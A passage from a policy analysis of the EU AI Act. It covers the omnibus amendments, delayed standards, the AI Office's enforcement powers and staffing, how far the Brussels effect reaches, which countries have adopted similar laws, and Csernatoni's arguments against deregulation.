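The omnibus also changed how the Act applies to machinery, where Pouget and Laux had described a loophole. The Commission must now write the high-risk requirements into the machinery regulation, so manufacturers won't have to apply two overlapping laws.

For most other high-risk systems, the substance changed little. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that they mainly gave the EU more time. Raposo's complaint differs from Pouget's, since she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but her conclusion also fits his analysis. A later deadline helps a company only if it learns in the meantime what it has to do. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg estimated that companies need the standards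 about a year before the rules apply. Companies that make hiring software would therefore need them by December 2026, and most of the standards aren't ready.

General-purpose models have no harmonised standards either, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any. The Commission relies on the code of practice instead. The code fills some of the gap Pouget and Zuhdi described, although Marcelin notes that following it does not give a company the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

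### Who enforces the Act now

Pouget and Laux expected the AI Office to have "limited decisionmaking authority" and mostly to advise and coordinate, but it became much more powerful. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, get access to the models for testing, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

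The AI Office also supervises some finished products. It enforces the bans and transparency rules for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for AI built into very large platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office therefore supervises a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model, while national authorities still supervise a small company's CV software.

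As its first steps under the new powers, the office opened a complaints mechanism, a whistleblower channel, and a reporting procedure for companies that build on other firms' models, according to CEPIS's *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Enter into Force*. These channels matter because outsiders, employees and business customers may notice a problem before the regulator does.

Csernatoni's warning about resources was accurate for the AI Office's early period. More than 100 days after its work began, the office still had no head for its AI safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. In under three months, the British AI safety institute had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI labs. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands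 Staffing* reported that the AI Office was still recruiting when its enforcement powers began, partly because its duties keep growing.

The national authorities are further behind. Member states had to name them by 2 August 2025. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only 8 of the 27 states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). As of 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had named both required types of authority, twelve that had made some progress, and six that had named none. Csernatoni worried about staffing at the AI Office but not about whether the national authorities would be set up on time. Pouget and Zuhdi came closer to the problem when they asked the EU to invest in experts for these authorities. If the standards are still vague in December 2027, officials in each country will have to decide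 for themselves whether a piece of hiring software is acceptable.

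## Does it expect the rest of the world to follow the Act?

EU leaders hoped the AI Act would shape AI far beyond Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) note in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, both called for a GDPR for AI in 2019. Csernatoni never expected the Act to have that much influence. In March 2024 she wrote that some of its provisions might strongly affect global markets, but Europe alone would not set a comprehensive international standard. By May 2025 she was more worried that the EU would loosen its rules and so lose the influence it had. Her first judgement has held up well, but there is less evidence for the second.

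### How EU rules spread

Bradford's "Brussels effect" takes two forms. In the *de facto* form, companies apply EU rules to customers everywhere because one version of a product is simpler than two. This is why websites around the world ask visitors to accept cookies. In the *de jure* form, other governments pass laws that resemble the EU's.

Siegmann and Anderljung set out the conditions that must hold for companies to extend EU rules to other markets. The EU market has to be too valuable to abandon, and most of its suppliers must also sell elsewhere. The rules must be stricter than those of other countries, and the EU needs the expertise to write and enforce them. Customers have to keep buying even if compliance makes the product more expensive or less useful. Finally, making a separate European version must cost more than selling the compliant one everywhere. Bradford's term for this last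 condition is "non-divisibility" (Crum 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*).

Governments may also copy the EU law because they think it is good, because the EU promotes it in international negotiations, or because the EU makes trade benefits depend on it. The *de facto* form can also lead to the *de jure* one, because companies that already follow EU rules worldwide will resist different rules at home.

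Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes both forms from a law's direct legal reach. The Act binds any company that sells AI to Europeans, wherever the company is based, so an American firm that complies in Europe is only obeying the law. The Act's rules have spread if the firm also follows them for its customers in Texas.

### Csernatoni's reasons for doubt

Csernatoni raised doubts about the Brussels effect in January 2024 and argued them more fully in a paper that March. Her most persuasive reason is that the Act competes with other rules. By then the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had published AI principles, and the G7 had agreed on a code of conduct for developers. Twenty-eight governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and the Council of Europe, a human-rights body separate from the EU, was drafting a treaty. Csernatoni calls this a "regime complex", a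 set of overlapping agreements, bodies and norms with no single authority above them. A government that wants to regulate AI can choose from many models, most of them less demanding than the Act.

The United States and China also had their own approaches. American policy relied mainly on voluntary guidance, while China had already regulated generative AI. Csernatoni thought global rules without China would achieve little, and including China would change what the rules were about.

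She added that the EU lacked a common foreign policy on AI. This matters most for the *de jure* form, since the EU has to persuade other governments in negotiations. In the talks on the Council of Europe treaty, for example, the Commission was preparing to resist a US-led attempt to exempt private companies.

Her remaining reason, Europe's weak AI industry, is less convincing. She cites figures showing that between 2015 and 2022 the United States attracted 40 percent of the world's venture capital and similar funding for AI, and Europe 12 percent. But the Brussels effect depends on Europe's consumers more than on its producers, and the GDPR spread even though the largest internet companies were American. A weak industry may still hurt the EU's standing. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that critics ask what right Europe has to impose rules on technologies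 in which it cannot compete.

Others writing for Carnegie were more hopeful. The Carnegie Endowment's *Harnessing Europe’s Narrative Power to Shape the Digital Future* (2024) described the unsettled state of AI governance as an opening for the EU to lead.

### Earlier and later forecasts

Csernatoni's verdict has the same structure and nearly the same wording as one Alex Engler published in June 2022, in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. Engler wrote that some parts of the Act would have important effects on global markets, but "Europe alone will not be setting a comprehensive new international standard for AI". Her notes do not list his article, but the similarity means the two should not count as independent forecasts. Engler also analysed which provisions would spread and why, which her paper does not do.

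He asked how easily a company could make a separate version for Europe. Factories run most cheaply when every unit is the same, so he expected manufacturers to follow the rules for AI in machines and medical devices outside Europe too. But he also expected foreign companies and governments to influence those rules through international standards bodies, which work closely with their European counterparts.

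The Act's effect outside Europe varies more for software. LinkedIn's algorithms for recommending job candidates learn from a single worldwide network, so a change made for Europe is likely to affect everyone. A developer that builds separate CV-screening models for different countries could follow the Act in Europe and skip expensive requirements, such as human oversight, elsewhere. Engler expected most websites to tell all visitors when they were talking to a chatbot, since adding a notice costs almost nothing.

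Siegmann and Anderljung, writing two months later, were more confident. They thought both forms of the Brussels effect were likely for parts of the Act, and named medical devices, some systems for managing workers, and some legal technology as strong candidates. They considered credit scoring and government systems less likely to follow EU rules abroad, because those markets are more regional. They also thought China was more likely than the United States to pass similar laws. Their forecast differs from Engler's mostly in emphasis, since he also expected large platforms to spread EU rules.

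Crum, writing after the Act became law, doubts that it will repeat the GDPR's success. He argues that the GDPR could build on older privacy law, whereas the risks of AI are much more uncertain. The Act also prescribes procedures more than results and leaves many details for later. Crum expects regulators around the world to watch and borrow from one another, with the EU as one participant among several. The delay to the technical standards supports his view, because other governments can't copy requirements that are still being written.

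Mok adds in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that many countries now want their own language models, trained on their own languages and cultures. If they succeed, fewer of their citizens will use products that multinational companies have designed partly for Europe.

### Which governments have followed

Governments have borrowed the Act's concepts more often than its obligations. Among the recent laws, Vietnam's comes closest to the Act. It took effect on 1 March 2026 and classifies systems by risk, using concepts similar to the Act's. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam’s first standalone AI law* calls this "a clear manifestation of the Brussels effect".

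South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, nearly two years before the EU's high-risk rules will apply. Moore explains in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* that the law sets requirements for transparency and high-risk systems and applies to foreign companies. But it is much milder than the EU's. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank in Washington, reports that developers need no outside audit before release and that fines are capped at 30 million won, or about €21,000. The law also provides tax breaks and research funds for Korean AI companies.

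Bologa surveyed other countries before these two laws took effect and found few imitators of the Act. Norway, which is closely tied to the EU's single market, is adopting the Act itself. Peru has two laws that resemble it, though analysts doubt that the country can enforce them. She found only two other countries drafting similar frameworks, Canada and Brazil. Canada's bill has since lapsed, and Brazil's was still before its legislature in May 2026, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Regulation* (2026).

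Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland had chosen lighter approaches when Bologa wrote. According to *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, China has largely taken its own approach.

The clearest sign of the Act's influence in the United States is Colorado's AI law, which American lawyers describe as influenced by the EU's approach. California's 2018 privacy law had already drawn on another EU law, the GDPR. But one state's AI law is weak evidence, and a legislator inspired by a foreign law is not responding to the market pressure that Bradford describes.

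The US federal government has moved in the opposite direction. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025. A month later, the United States and Britain refused to sign a joint statement at the Paris AI summit, though China and every EU member state supported it. Csernatoni had predicted in her December 2024 post that Brussels and Washington would diverge on AI governance.

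Bologa's survey gives several reasons for the Act's limited appeal. The Act combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in a text that even EU lawyers struggle to understand. It also makes companies pay for assessments and documentation before they can sell anything. And many governments see more benefit than risk in AI, whereas they did not see privacy violations that way.

Two papers question whether more countries should copy the Act. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) warns poorer countries against it, arguing that rules modelled on the GDPR have already reduced their innovation. As Crum summarises it, Almada and Radu's *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024) argues that product-safety law is a poor tool for protecting fundamental rights, so countries that copied the Act could end up with weak protection.

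### Whether companies apply it elsewhere

The evidence on companies is harder to interpret. The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined 2,973 companies around the world and found that 47 percent of those citing the Act in their public disclosures were based outside the EU. According to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026), the foundation sees this as evidence of a Brussels effect, though one "not yet broad-based".

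The figure shows that foreign companies are paying attention to the Act, but not that they apply it to customers outside Europe. Many of them presumably sell in the EU and have to comply there, and a company can cite a law in its annual report without changing its products.

The code of practice for general-purpose models would be a better test. Siegmann and Anderljung suggested that developers of such models might follow EU rules everywhere, so that any product built on a model would be easier to sell in Europe. This seems most likely for safety testing, because a company that trains one model for the whole world cannot easily test only the European copy for its ability to help with a cyberattack. It could more easily limit other duties to Europe, such as sending documents to the AI Office. Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of what the code's signatories do inside and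 outside the EU, so the argument is still a prediction.

### The case against deregulation

By May 2025 the Commission had dropped the AI liability directive and was promising simpler rules to help European companies compete. Csernatoni argued in her second long paper that this would harm the EU without solving its problem.

She started with the reasons why Europe lags in AI. Most of her figures come from a September 2024 report on the European economy by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank:

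- Only 11 percent of EU companies used AI, while the target for 2030 was 75 percent.
- The United States had produced 73 percent of foundation models since 2017, and China 15 percent.
- In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion of venture capital for AI, compared with $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China.
- Four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European.

Csernatoni blamed a shortage of investors willing to take risks, a market divided along national lines, and dependence on foreign infrastructure. Amazon, Google and Microsoft held nearly 70 percent of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider held 2 percent. Weaker rules would not change any of this, but they would reduce democratic oversight of large companies and make the EU less credible as a rule-maker. Europe could then lack both a strong AI industry and influence over the AI industry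 elsewhere.

Csernatoni made three recommendations. The EU should spend more public money on AI in ways that attract private capital, so that promising start-ups don't move abroad or get sold to foreign buyers. It should build the "EuroStack", a European supply of chips, computing, data and software. She cites an estimate by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, that full digital independence would cost €300 billion over ten years. The EU should also clarify its rules on dual-use AI. This is the only recommendation about regulation, and it would add rules.

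Her claim that capital matters more than regulation is plausible. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, the Commission estimated that the Act as first proposed would add 6 to 10 percent to the cost of developing high-risk systems, and a study it had commissioned estimated up to 17 percent. They estimate that high-risk systems make up 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. If development spending is divided in the same way, even a 17 percent increase for high-risk systems would raise total development costs by less than 3 percent. The United States attracted more than eight times as much venture capital as the EU in 2023. The estimates leave out the duties for general-purpose models, which were added later, but those would have to be enormously expensive to matter as much as the difference in capital.

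But Csernatoni also concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules, "whether justified or not", deters founders and investors before they start. Some choose safer projects and others leave. If this is true, regulation is one of the causes of the capital shortage, and visibly simpler rules might attract investment even if they saved companies little money. Her concession is also hard to reconcile with her December 2024 post, in which she called strict rules a competitive advantage because they would attract companies that value compliance. She named no company that had come to Europe for that reason.

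Her account of the American lead has a similar problem. She writes that the United States and China dominate because of state-backed investment, not looser rules. Yet her main American example is Stargate, a privately funded $500 billion data-centre project. By her description, the government contributes faster permits and guaranteed access to cheap energy and water.

Draghi gives regulation more weight. In Csernatoni's summary, he attributes Europe's lack of competitiveness largely to inconsistent and restrictive rules. Inconsistent rules also help divide the European market, so simplifying them would address one of the causes she accepts. She agrees that simpler rules and more uniform enforcement would help, but only alongside investment.

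American industry has a different complaint. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) argues that the Act's costs and possible fines fall mainly on US companies, because they are the leading suppliers of AI to Europe, and that this could help China catch up. This may be a good reason for Washington to oppose the Act, but it does not show that the Act is holding back European companies.

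### Does loosening the rules cost the EU influence?

Csernatoni sounded more flexible two weeks later, in the question-and-answer piece of June 2025. Ülgen, who did not give his own view of the Act, asked her whether it would cause lasting friction with the United States. She replied that the two sides might agree on basic principles such as human oversight, though probably not under Trump. She thought that "a dose of pragmatism" could make the Act less divisive, but that the EU would lose credibility if it watered the law down too far. She did not specify how much change would be too much.

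In the same month, Richard Youngs, a senior fellow at Carnegie Europe who studies democracy, questioned the link between regulation and democratic oversight. In *Rethinking EU Digital Policies*, Youngs (2025) supports strong rules for technology companies but argues that such rules give governments and the Commission more power without giving citizens a greater say. He mentions the AI Act only in passing, writing that adding civil society groups to its monitoring bodies would be welcome but fall "woefully short" of democracy. If he is right, loosening the Act would reduce democratic control less than Csernatoni fears, because the Act never provided much.

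Her warning about lost influence is also hard to reconcile with her earlier paper, because the EU has less influence to lose if it was never going to set the global standard. Most of the countries that chose lighter rules did so before the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules in November 2025, and Vietnam passed its EU-style law three weeks after that proposal. Bologa's explanations even suggest that more countries might copy a shorter and cheaper Act.

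The EU's own priorities have also changed. Its June 2025 international digital strategy puts security and competitiveness ahead of exporting rules, according to Digital Watch's *Europe's new digital diplomacy*.

The delay probably does more damage to the *de facto* form. Until December 2027, makers of hiring software have no binding high-risk rules in Europe that they could also follow elsewhere. In the meantime, they may design their products around other countries' laws.
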